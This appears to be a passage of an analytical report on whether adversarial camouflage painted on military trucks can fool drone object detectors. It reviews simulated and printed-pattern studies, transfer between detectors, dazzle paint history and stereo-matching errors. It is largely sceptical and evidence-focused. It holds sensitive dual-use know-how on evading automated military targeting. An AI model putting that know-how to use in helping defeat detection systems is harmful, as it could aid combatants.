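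The researchers took 4,320 pictures of the simulated car in CARLA for each pattern, covering every combination of 18 directions, ten angles from level to straight above, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, and six kinds of weather and light. They computed the R-PGA pattern against YOLOv3 only.

| Detector | Plain car | GRAC pattern | R-PGA pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
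| YOLOX | 74.0 | 37.0 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| PVT | 73.1 | 45.6 | 25.2 |

The scores for the plain car are low, probably because the detectors were trained on everyday photographs and the test includes cars seen from directly overhead, in fog and in the dark. The pattern therefore could not lower the scores as much as in the other studies. The researchers didn't test a random pattern, so it's unclear how much of the fall any bold paint would have caused. Given the results for ACTIVE's controls, bold paint alone could account for a good part of the fall.

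### Networks the designer has not seen

The R-PGA pattern seems to transfer very well between networks trained on the same COCO photographs, since four of the five that its designers had not used did about as badly as YOLOv3. The pattern had less effect on two stronger detectors that Lou and colleagues also tested. It lowered DINO's score from 89.9 to 74.2, and that of GLIP, which was trained on text as well as images, from 93.9 to 67.5.

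Fang and colleagues report that their patterns lowered average precision by at least 47.1 points (written as 47.1% in the paper) on detectors not used in training. The smallest drop, from 85.6 to 38.5, was for Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs edited by a generator trained against ViTDet. YOLOv8's score fell from 90.7 to about 39 on the same kind of photograph, and from 95.4 to between 19 and 25 on the aerial pictures. When they asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a vehicle, accuracy on the everyday photographs fell from 87.5% to about 32%. The chatbots that recognised the striped KamAZ truck may therefore be easier to fool than that test suggested, at least with an optimised pattern.

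Some of this fall probably comes from the restyling itself rather than from the optimisation transferring. Restyling alone lowered Faster R-CNN's and ViTDet's scores by 14 to 29 points, and it would presumably lower YOLOv8's too. The study doesn't report how the unseen detectors scored on vehicles that were only restyled, so the two effects can't be separated.

The patterns also transfer unevenly to other detectors, and it's hard to predict which networks will resist them. The Fraunhofer patterns, optimised against a single version of YOLOv10, lowered the scores of other YOLO detectors by an average of 37 points compared with random patterns. The fall was 51 points for another version of YOLOv10 but only 18 for YOLOv9e, a large network.

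In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found even wider differences with clothing designed to hide people from drones. In simulation, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the person in 93% of cases. With the same pattern, the related Mask R-CNN missed 96%, YOLOv9 missed 56% and YOLOv3 missed 40%. When they computed the pattern against YOLOv8 instead, YOLOv8 missed 67%, Mask R-CNN missed 79% and YOLOv9 missed only 14%, so anyone who had tested it only on the first two would have greatly overestimated its effect on YOLOv9.

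Liu and colleagues, who work on vehicles at the Harbin Institute of Technology, write that the effect of adversarial camouflage on unknown networks often "declines precipitously". They blame patterns that fit the peculiarities of one network too closely. The obvious remedy is to compute a pattern against several networks at once, but their gradients can conflict. If one detector's score falls when the door gets lighter and another's falls when it gets darker, the two changes cancel. The researchers measure this with the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

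S = (gₐ · g_b) / (|gₐ| |g_b|)

S is 1 if the texture changes computed from each network are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Networks that produce very similar changes add little to each other, but if the changes conflict too much, a vehicle's limited surface leaves little room to accommodate them all. Liu and colleagues adjust the conflicting gradients before combining them, and report better transfer than earlier methods. Some difficulty will probably remain, because the pattern's success still depends on the secret network resembling the ones in the set.

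### A small test with a projector

Fang and colleagues also ran a limited physical test of their method. They printed small 3D models, including cars 18 centimetres long, projected the original photographs onto them in a nearly dark room, and photographed the result with a phone. They then generated camouflaged versions of those phone photographs, projected them onto the models and photographed the models again.

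The detector missed the vehicle in all 15 images, an attack success rate of 100%, but its confidence threshold was high: 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the everyday ones. The researchers chose these values because they worked best on validation images. They report only that the camouflaged vehicles scored below 0.55 in one group and below 0.71 in another, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might have found some of them. The program had also generated each image for the exact position from which the phone took the picture. The test shows that the effect can persist after projection and photography, but not whether it would work with paint on a moving vehicle. Tests with printed patterns on real objects are better evidence for that.

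### From the simulator to a supply road

The biggest obstacle for the Russian painters is access to the network. For nearly every optimised pattern above, the designer started with a detector whose weights they had. Without the Hornet's software, Russian designers would have to compute a pattern against public networks. In most of these transfer tests, the detectors were trained on the same photographs as the network under attack. A military detector trained on Ukrainian combat video would differ in both training images and design, and none of these studies tested that case. A pattern would probably transfer less well to such a detector, though the detector may have kept some of the same weaknesses if its engineers started from a public YOLO network and trained it further.

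The DAS and FCA textures fitted one model of car in one simulated town, as Suryanto and colleagues note. An army knows the shape of its own trucks, so fitting a texture to them is less of a problem than putting the pattern in the right place. A canvas cover sags, cargo changes the outline, and a soldier with a brush can't reproduce a computed texture exactly. The photograph-editing method has a more basic limitation, because it computes a separate pattern for each picture and a truck can carry only one.

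Researchers still use YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, as their main target in 2026. Newer and larger networks such as DINO, GLIP and YOLOv9e resisted the patterns much better, but a cheap drone may not have the computing power to run them. Much of Ukraine's visual AI reportedly relies on YOLOv8, which the TACO pattern defeated almost completely in simulation. Tests on old detectors therefore probably exaggerate the danger to the best detectors more than the danger to those on small drones.

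The distances are much less realistic. In the earlier example, a truck 400 metres away appears 20 pixels long. The same camera would show a 4.5-metre car as 225 pixels long at 20 metres, the greatest distance in the R-PGA test. Most of a detailed pattern would blur away on the distant truck. Cars in the New Zealand pictures are closer to the truck's size, at about 36 pixels long, and optimised patterns still worked on them. But the program edited those pictures directly and could place each change exactly where it had the most effect. On a real truck, the boundaries between pixels fall in a different place in every frame.

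## Printed patterns tested with real cameras

On a real vehicle, the ink, sunlight, viewing angle and camera all change a pattern before it reaches the detector, whereas in a simulation the detector receives the pattern exactly as the program computed it. Only a few researchers have tested how much of a pattern's effect on the detector remains after these changes when vehicles are seen from above, and their results conflict.

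### From the file to the photograph

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tried to account for these losses. They computed square decals for vehicle roofs and built the limits of printing and photography into the computation.

The first limit is the printer's colour accuracy. The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the result with the intended colours. The typical error was 14 units on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. A program that doesn't account for this will compute patterns that the printer can't reproduce.

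The decal also has to lie on one flat panel. A pattern that stretches across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed may work in an edited picture, but nobody could attach it to a real truck. Even on a flat roof panel, a two-metre decal seen from 70 degrees off vertical looks only about 68 centimetres long in one direction. Glare and shade also change its colours.

The loss of fine detail is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a square pattern has R cells along each side and is s metres wide, and each image pixel covers g metres. The number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel is

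ρ = R · g / s

The main decals in the study had 256 cells along a side of 2.0 metres, and the researchers designed them for a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres. Each pixel is therefore 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 cells wide and averages about 51 cells, and the whole decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image. The researchers had the program blur the pattern to match, so that its effect wouldn't depend on detail the camera would lose.

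A painted stripe's width in pixels is its real width divided by g. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a 20-centimetre stripe is 3.6 pixels wide, which is enough for a detector's filters to respond to both edges. At 40 centimetres per pixel, as in the earlier example of the truck 400 metres away, the stripe is half a pixel wide. If the light and dark stripes are both 20 centimetres wide, every pixel covers one of each, and the truck looks evenly grey.

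The camera in that example would have to be within about 200 metres for each stripe to fill a pixel, which is roughly the minimum for telling it from its neighbours. The Hornet reportedly locks on from 300 to 500 metres, so its software may first recognise a truck when the stripes are still a blur. But a lens with four times the focal length would make each stripe two pixels wide at 400 metres.

### A roof decal in simulation

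Before printing anything, Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals in a simulated city, from heights of about 20 to 60 metres. They designed the decals with a program, using pictures of seven vehicles, and tested them on 2,534 pictures of three others, a box truck and two pickups. The program had access to the internals of two networks, the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation network SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. The tests also included nine other networks that the program had not used.

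As a control, the researchers put an unoptimised design of the same size on the same roofs. The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that each detector missed.

| Detector | Unoptimised design | Computed, any colours | Computed, printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

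After the control is subtracted, the largest effect is 2.6 percentage points, on YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8. The unoptimised design alone accounts for between a third and nine tenths of the misses. Poor transfer between detectors can't be the main reason for the small effect, because the decals added less than 2 percentage points even against RetinaNet, the detector they were meant for. Many of the misses may also have been narrow. In the researchers' examples, the scores fell only to 0.42–0.49, just under the 0.5 threshold, so a drone with a threshold of 0.4 would still have found those vehicles.

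These effects are far smaller than those of the ACTIVE and R-PGA patterns, but those patterns covered the whole car and were tested on detectors trained mostly on everyday photographs. Shrestha and colleagues covered only part of the roof and had trained their detectors further on aerial pictures from the same simulated city. A military detector trained on drone video is probably more like theirs.

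The decals worked better against segmentation networks. The printable decal made SegFormer-B0 miss 12.7% of vehicles, compared with 0.1% for the unoptimised design. DeepLabv3, an outlier, missed 76.8%, compared with 17.3%. But a plain grey square of the same size made SegFormer-B0 miss 8.2% of vehicles, so the printable decal added only 4.5 percentage points over that control.

Markings often made the box truck easier to recognise. SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of the truck's large, featureless body. A grey square on the roof brought the network's outline closer to the real one in 96% of the pictures, and the unoptimised design did so in 98%. The computed decal also improved the fit, but by less than the unoptimised design. A supply truck with a canvas cover also has a large, plain top, so stripes there might make it easier to recognise.

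Limiting the program to printable colours made the decals more effective against three of the six ordinary segmentation networks and less effective against two of the four detectors. The choice of hues seems to matter more than the number of colours or their vividness. Three random palettes, each with eight colours of similar brightness and vividness, produced success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against SegFormer-B0, a difference the researchers could not explain.

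### Height and angle

The decals affected detectors too little for the researchers to find a clear trend with height or angle. In views from almost straight above, however, the printable decal had less effect on SegFormer-B0 as height increased. It made the model miss 69.1% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% at 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

This fall is expected from the band limit, because each pixel averages more of the pattern as the camera climbs. The researchers designed the decal for 5.6 centimetres per pixel, which the simulated camera reaches at a height of about 40 metres, but it still worked far better below 30 metres. Each of the four figures comes from only 55 to 68 pictures of three vehicles, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall is too large to be explained by chance alone.

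The viewing angle had a similar effect. Across all heights, the success rate was 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical and 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees. Beyond 60 degrees, none of 80 attempts succeeded. Some of this decline may have occurred because the researchers made the decal with a program trained only on views within 8 degrees of vertical. Lighting mattered less, with rates of 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening.

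A Hornet that flies at 200 metres and locks on to a truck 400 metres away sees it from 60 degrees off vertical, or from a shallower angle if it flies lower. At these angles, a roof decal like this one would be close to useless. The striped trucks also have paint on their sides, which are more visible from there, but a trial of roof decals doesn't measure how much the side paint helps.

### One picture or every picture

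Demonstrations of computed patterns often show a vehicle going completely unrecognized. Shrestha and colleagues tested one possible reason, that the program made the pattern for that one picture. They took 24 pictures from almost straight above and computed a separate decal for each. They compared these with decals that had to work on all vehicles, testing both kinds against the same network, SegFormer-B0.

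| Decal | Vehicles missed | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all vehicles, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| One for all vehicles, no limits on the pattern | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One per picture, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per picture, no limits on the pattern | 100% | 47.0% |

The last column shows how far the effect extends beyond the decal. A decal made for one picture also caused the network to miss a large part of the bare bodywork, while a decal made for every vehicle caused it to miss mostly the area underneath, as also happens when an ordinary object covers the roof.

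The researchers scored the single-picture decals on the same pictures the program had used to compute them, with no changes in light or position, so the results give an upper limit on what a pattern could do. This helps explain the large effects in Fang and colleagues' work, since their image generator also made a new pattern for each photograph.

### Photographs of model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal at a small scale and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, in three kinds of light. Models are a reasonable substitute in one respect, because an object a tenth of the size fills the same number of pixels at a tenth of the distance. In 21 of the pairs, the distance corresponded to a height within the range of the simulation. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, both with and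 without the decal.

A run of 21 failures doesn't prove that the decal never works. If it hides a vehicle with probability p, and each photograph is an independent trial, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The researchers calculated how large p could be before 21 failures in a row became less than 5% likely:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

If the true success rate were 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in twenty, and at higher rates they would be rarer. The trial therefore makes a rate above 13.3% unlikely but doesn't rule out lower ones, including the 12.1% that the researchers report for near-vertical views in simulation. For this reason, they don't claim that the decal lost its effect in print.

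The test was even weaker for a detector. Across the whole simulation, this decal made RetinaNet miss 5.1% of vehicles. At that rate, the decal would fail in all 21 photographs about a third of the time, and it would take 58 failures in a row to make a 5.1% success rate implausible. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the trial is closer to seven independent attempts than to 21, and seven failures put the upper limit on the decal's success rate at about 35%.

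One decal did succeed, in a pair the researchers left out of the 21 because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the trend with height, but a single success is weak evidence about the success rate.

The researchers say their result does not extend to full-size vehicles outdoors. The model vehicles stood indoors or on a driveway, and the camera looked almost straight down. Full-size bodywork may reflect light differently, and filming from a drone adds haze, vibration and movement.

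### Full-size cars

In an early attempt to hide vehicles from an aerial detector, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) only pasted patterns into images and did not print them, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Even in these edited images, the effect weakened with distance, as Shrestha and colleagues note.

Du and colleagues then tried printed patterns with real cars. They put a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, or laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector, a YOLOv3 network that they had trained further on aerial pictures of cars.

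In the street, the roof sheets lowered the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its value without them. In the car park, the score fell to 21% of its original value for a blue car, 51% for a grey one and 75% for a white one. The ground strips, which the researchers printed only for the street, lowered it to 43% and 75%. If a car originally scored 0.9, the largest of these reductions would bring its score down to about 0.18 and the smallest to about 0.67. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car at the lower score but still report it at the higher one.

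Du and colleagues report no control test with printed random patterns, but they pasted random patterns into photographs of the same places. On roofs, these lowered scores by an average of 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the computed patterns. If printed random patterns have a similar effect, the computed design probably explains much of the fall in scores in the printed street test. It may explain none of the fall for the grey and white cars in the car park, whose scores dropped by 49% and 25% with the printed patterns.

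In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital part of this work with the same kind of detector and added an arrangement with strips on only two sides of the car. The table gives the detector's mAP for the side street.

| Position of the pattern | No pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
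| Around the car | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| On two sides | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee conclude that the fall comes mainly from the computed design. Their mAP figures don't support this for the first two arrangements, where the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost in the first and 29 of the 49 in the second. The average scores fit their conclusion better, since a random roof pattern lowered them by 29% and a computed one by 73%. Even so, the random pattern reduced detection considerably, and by much more than the unoptimised design did in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation.

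It is also unclear whether preparing a pattern for bad weather helps, because the two measures give opposite results. Woo and Lee, like Du and colleagues before them, found that patterns computed with simulated rain, fog and snow lowered the detector's scores by less than patterns computed without them. But in ordinary test images, the patterns computed with weather reduced mAP slightly more in all three arrangements.

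Woo and Lee also present results from a printed trial, but their table cites Du and colleagues and repeats that paper's figures, and the numbers of video frames match too. The two papers should therefore count as one physical trial. Shrestha and colleagues overlook this when they cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence that patterns lose much of their effect in print, and separately cite Du and colleagues as evidence that the effect carries over.

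The clearest failure was a test by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fixed printed patterns about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route through a Californian desert property. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers ran four versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN on the video and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

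The same patterns had worked well when the researchers pasted them into images, including images of the desert. For a detector trained on a military Humvee, the larger pattern cut mAP from 71 to 2, while a random one of the same size left it at 71. But the patterns mainly produced false detections and did little to hide the vehicle. The Humvee detector's average recall, which reflects the share of vehicles it finds, fell only from 77 to 73. If the printed patterns had worked, they might have caused false detections around the Jeep without concealing it.

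Hartnett and colleagues suspect that size was the main problem. One detector had learned from satellite images with 30 centimetres per pixel. At that scale, a pattern 160 pixels wide would cover 48 metres of ground, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In a digital check, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. The team had prepared only one pattern for changes of scale, and that did not help. Bright sun, glare and dust clouds also hindered both the patterns and the detectors.

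### Why the trials disagree

The three physical trials differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain their results.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Images used to compute the pattern | Photographs of the test sites | Aerial and satellite images of other places | Simulated city |
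| Result | Average score fell by 25% to 80% | No frame worked as intended | None of 21 vehicles hidden |

Height may help explain why the patterns worked on the cars but failed on the Jeep, since the drone was two to three times as far from the Jeep. It can't explain why the decals failed on the models, because the patterns on the cars still lowered scores at a height of 60 metres, more than any of the equivalent heights for the models.

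The images used to compute the patterns seem more important. Du and colleagues computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, taken from the same height, so it had to work only in that place, on whatever cars were there. Hartnett and colleagues' patterns had to work at a site that was not in the images used to compute them, although one of the image collections showed a Humvee in the Californian desert. Shrestha and colleagues' decal had to suit many vehicles and positions, keep to printable colours and stay close to a given design. These requirements weakened it even before printing. In one pair of smaller decals, the full set of restrictions cut the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

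The detectors also differed. RetinaNet had been trained on the same simulated city used in the tests, and it recognised nearly all of the plain models. The YOLOv3 detector in the successful trial had an mAP of only 50 on its own test images, and a weaker detector may be easier to disturb. The studies also measured effects differently. Du and colleagues count a fall in the average score even if the detector still finds the car, whereas Shrestha and colleagues count only vehicles that the detector misses. This difference in measures can explain some of the disagreement, but not the largest falls, which would take a car well below most thresholds.

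Conditions over a supply road are closer to those in the two failures, since a drone comes from different heights and directions. Du and colleagues showed that a printed pattern can work from above when its designer knows the network, the place and the height of the camera. The Russian painters probably know none of these in advance.

### A wrapped Toyota and a roadside camera

The best-known recent test took place in August 2026, when Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity specialist, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera. The camera was made by Flock, whose number-plate readers many US police forces use. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective". The test was part of a project called noRecognition, which also sells clothing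 with such patterns.

Swearingen's program learned by trial and error to produce patterns that Swearingen says defeat all 11 open-source detectors tested. The tests, about 31.7 million of them, were digital (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), so they do not show how often a detector would miss a wrapped car filmed by a real camera.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes Donut Media's video of the road test. The camera detected the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, it saves a picture only above 75%, so the wrap needed to lower the score by just over 15 points. The camera still detected the car when its body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

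This is a demonstration on one car and one type of camera. The published accounts leave out how many times the team drove past and how often the camera missed the car in each state. They also mention no control, such as a plain grey wrap over the same bodywork and windows. Without one, we can't tell whether the camera missed the car because of the pattern or because the windows were covered.

A wrap over the entire body wasn't enough while the windows remained visible, even though the camera was close enough to capture far more of the pattern than a distant drone could. The Russian painters have covered wheels and tyres as well as bodywork, but they can't paint over the windscreen, because the driver has to see through it.

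## Misjudged size, heading and distance

A drone's software could detect a striped truck and still misjudge its size, distance or heading. Navies painted ships in the First World War to cause such errors, and psychologists have since measured how much such paint misleads people. Engineers have studied the equivalent errors in machines, mainly for self-driving cars.

### Why navies painted their ships

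A submarine captain in 1917 had to aim a torpedo where the target would be when the torpedo arrived, so he needed to know the ship's speed and heading. Murphy and Bellamy (2009) explain in *The Dazzling Zoologist* that dazzle paint was meant to confuse German captains about a ship's size, outline, course and speed, so that they would misdirect the torpedo or give up the attack.

An earlier scheme was instead meant to defeat the enemy's rangefinders in battles expected at very long range. In September 1914 the zoologist John Graham Kerr sent the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, a plan to break up the outlines of warships with irregular white patches. An officer on HMS Implacable wrote that fellow officers endorsed the idea, especially the claim that it made range-finding harder, but this was only their opinion.

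About 4,000 merchant ships and 400 warships received dazzle paint, but the wartime losses can't show whether it worked. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) lists 1,523 Allied ships sunk, damaged or captured in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when dazzle began, and 1,649 in 1918. Submarine activity roughly tripled in 1917, however, and historians usually credit the fall in losses in 1918 to the convoys introduced in mid-1917.

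The Admiralty also compared painted ships with unpainted ones. Submarines attacked the painted ships on 1.47% of voyages and the unpainted ships on 1.12%. However, 38% of the painted ships were over 5,000 tons, against 13% of the unpainted ones, and submarine captains may have preferred large targets. Wavell Room's *dazzling ships of the first world war* (2019) quotes a report of July 1918, which concluded that "the statistics do not prove it is disadvantageous". The report suggested that the navy might continue painting ships because the paint cost little and raised the crews' morale.

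The Americans were more enthusiastic. They often repeated that the enemy had sunk only 1% of their painted ships, but *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025) points out that they did not compare this figure with the losses of unpainted ships.

### How far dazzle misled people about heading

In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first experiment to measure how much painted patterns misled observers about a ship's heading. Six observers, one of them a naval lieutenant, looked through a periscope at model ships and turned a dial to show where each ship seemed to be heading. Most of the 12 paint designs used false perspective, in which the pattern changes towards the bow as it would if the bow were farther away. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60° for the patterned ships and almost none for plain grey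 or black ones.

Meese and Strong re-analysed the results and found that the paint accounted for only a small part of these errors. Blodgett had ignored the direction of each error when averaging, so opposite errors added up instead of cancelling. Some of the arithmetic was wrong, and there was no record of who had judged the plain ships or how often. Meese and Strong discarded 40 of the 288 results, including 20 with errors above 90°, many of which came from mistaking the stern for the bow.

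In the remaining results, the observers judged ships that were coming partly towards them to be pointing 31.4° too far away. They judged ships that were going partly away to be pointing 18.0° too far towards them. Two separate effects can explain this pattern. One pulls every ship towards the horizon, so that it looks more side-on than it is, and the other, called twist, turns every bow away from the observer. The effects add up for approaching ships and partly cancel for departing ones, so their sizes are:

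pull to the horizon = (31.4° + 18.0°) / 2 = 24.7°

twist = (31.4° − 18.0°) / 2 = 6.7°

Leaving out one design that had no clear false perspective raises the twist to 7.2°. The twist is small but probably real, because it went in the same direction for all 12 designs. If the direction were random, that would happen once in 4,096 experiments.

Viewers judge a ship's heading to be closer to parallel with the horizon than it is, even without patterned paint. Meese and Strong showed 16 people photographs of Blodgett's painted models and copies edited to plain grey. This error was 19.4° for both, and the paint made the bow appear to twist only 3.1° farther away. The photographs were not ideal for measuring twist, but the results make Blodgett's near-perfect scores for plain ships hard to believe.

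Geometry explains much of the tendency to judge ships as closer to side-on than they are. A distant ship's apparent length is proportional to the sine of the angle between its course and the line of sight. At 70° the ship still appears 94% as long as it does side-on, and its silhouette is the same as at 110°. An observer who doesn't know the ship's true length therefore has little evidence of its heading, and side-on is a sensible guess.

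Lovell and colleagues had found the same two effects in an online experiment in which 16 people judged the heading of a computer model of the liner Mauretania. Regular rows of circles that shrank towards the bow produced a twist of about 10°. Plain grey produced a twist of 3.6°, and the liner's wartime pattern added only about 1° to that. The pull to the horizon was at least three times as large as the twist with every design, though it was weaker in people with more sailing experience.

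### What a 10° error does to a torpedo

The captain has to aim ahead of the ship by an angle that depends on both speeds and on the ship's heading:

sin(lead angle) = (ship's speed / torpedo's speed) × sin(heading relative to the line of sight)

Lovell and colleagues simulated several cases, including a ship 150 metres long, 750 metres away and moving at 22.5 knots. Suppose a captain fires a 35-knot torpedo at this ship. If the ship is crossing at right angles to the line of sight and the captain misjudges its heading by 10°, the lead angle is off by less than 1°, because the sine of the heading angle hardly changes near 90°. The torpedo hits about 10 metres from the middle of the ship. If the ship is heading diagonally away, at 45° to the line of sight, and the captain thinks it is turned 10° farther away, the torpedo misses, passing about 160 metres behind the middle of the ship.

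When a ship is heading away, the captain's tendency to see it as travelling along the horizon partly cancels the paint's twist to its apparent heading, which improves the captain's aim. In the full simulation, painted ships were about as easy to hit as grey ones. A strong twist did protect long, fast ships at the greater distances, provided that the captain was experienced enough to resist the tendency to see them as travelling along the horizon.

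Lovell and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Bekers and colleagues that is closer to the case of the trucks because it tested software. The program was trained to recognise ships from unpainted computer models. In bright weather, dazzle paint on two test ships lowered the program's accuracy from 72% to 56%, while in poor weather the paint made little difference. This supports the idea that unfamiliar paint can interfere with recognition, but the experiment didn't measure heading or distance.

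### Judged speed

In *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* (Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues, 2011), people watched patterned rectangles cross a screen and chose the faster of two. High-contrast zigzags and checks looked about 7% slower than a plain rectangle, but only when they crossed the field of view at 20° per second. At 3.3° per second they had no effect, and neither did faint patterns. Horizontal and vertical stripes made no significant difference at either speed.

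The fast condition corresponds to a Land Rover passing 70 metres away at 90 kilometres per hour. A rocket-propelled grenade takes about half a second to cover that distance, during which the vehicle moves 12.5 metres. If the gunner underestimates the speed by 7%, the grenade lands about 90 centimetres behind the point of aim, which could save the people inside.

A truck driving at 60 kilometres per hour across the view of a drone 400 metres away moves at only about 2.4° per second. Zooming in would make it move faster on the operator's screen, but the more common pattern on the Russian trucks is roughly straight stripes, which had no effect in the experiment. The paint is therefore unlikely to mislead an operator much about speed. It may even make the truck easier to pick out. Lovell and colleagues mention a touch-screen experiment in which people caught dazzle-patterned targets faster than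 plain ones.

### Distance from the size of a box

As in the earlier calculation, software with one camera can estimate distance from a vehicle's known size:

distance = focal length × true width / image width

"Width" here means the side of the vehicle that runs across the picture. Because the software divides by the width of the detector's box, a box drawn 20% too narrow makes the vehicle seem 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as far away. A box 20% too wide causes a smaller error, making the vehicle seem 17% nearer.

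The table applies the formula to the earlier example of an eight-metre truck filmed side-on from 400 metres away by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The last row shows the same truck from behind, where it is 2.5 metres wide.

| What goes wrong | Box width in pixels | Width the software assumes | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 8 m | 400 m |
| The box misses the tail | 16 | 8 m | 500 m |
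| The box takes in a shadow | 24 | 8 m | 333 m |
| The detector labels the truck a car | 20 | 4.5 m | 225 m |
| The software takes a rear view for a side view | 6.25 | 8 m | 1,280 m |

Giving a vehicle the wrong label or the wrong view causes larger errors than drawing a badly fitting box around it. Paint could contribute to any of these mistakes, for example by making the cab hard to tell from the tail. The aerial trials with printed patterns mostly counted missed vehicles or measured detection scores, so they provide little evidence of how often paint causes such mistakes or how much a box shrinks when the detector still finds the vehicle.

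### Why repeated stripes confuse two cameras

Two cameras side by side see a near object in slightly different places, as two eyes do. Software can calculate the distance from this shift:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are 30 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between their pictures. To find the shift, the software takes a small patch from the left picture and searches the same row of the right picture for the best match. This works well if the patch is unlike its neighbours.

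Now suppose that the object has upright stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres. At 20 metres the repeats are 5 pixels apart, so the patch matches equally well at shifts of 10, 15 and 20 pixels. Only the middle one is right. The other two put the object at 30 metres and 15 metres. For a match that is wrong by one repeat, the error depends only on the gap between the cameras and the distance from one stripe to the next:

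false distance = true distance × gap / (gap ± repeat)

The plus sign gives the match that places the object too near, and the minus sign gives the one that places it too far away. If the stripes repeat every 40 centimetres, which is more than the gap between the cameras, a match that is off by one full repeat cannot make the object seem too far away, but it can make the object seem less than half as far away as it is.

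Old naval rangefinders had the same weakness. They also combined two images from different positions, and Scott-Samuel and colleagues note that a repeating pattern makes it hard to match the parts of one image to the other. *Dazzle camouflage and the confusion effect* describes a theory that people misjudge the motion of a pattern in a similar way, by mistaking one edge for the next.

Only regular patterns cause this problem. One of the first reports on the Russian trucks described stripes of varying width. A patch large enough to contain several uneven stripes has only one good match, so the paint may even help the software, which finds almost nothing to match on a plain panel. In *PatchPoison* (2026), checkerboards disrupted software that builds 3D models from many photographs more than lines or circles did, because checkerboards contain many corners that look alike.

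### The University of Florida study

A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi conducted the largest recent study of this weakness with two Japanese universities, for the November 2026 meeting of ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team tested several sensors, conventional matching programs and AI models that estimate depth from two cameras, and found the same basic weakness in all of them.

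In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system then underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Other patterns can make an obstacle seem farther away. A small pattern is enough if it is in the right place, and ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the same error. The university does not report how large or frequent the errors were, so it is hard to say how serious they would be on a road.

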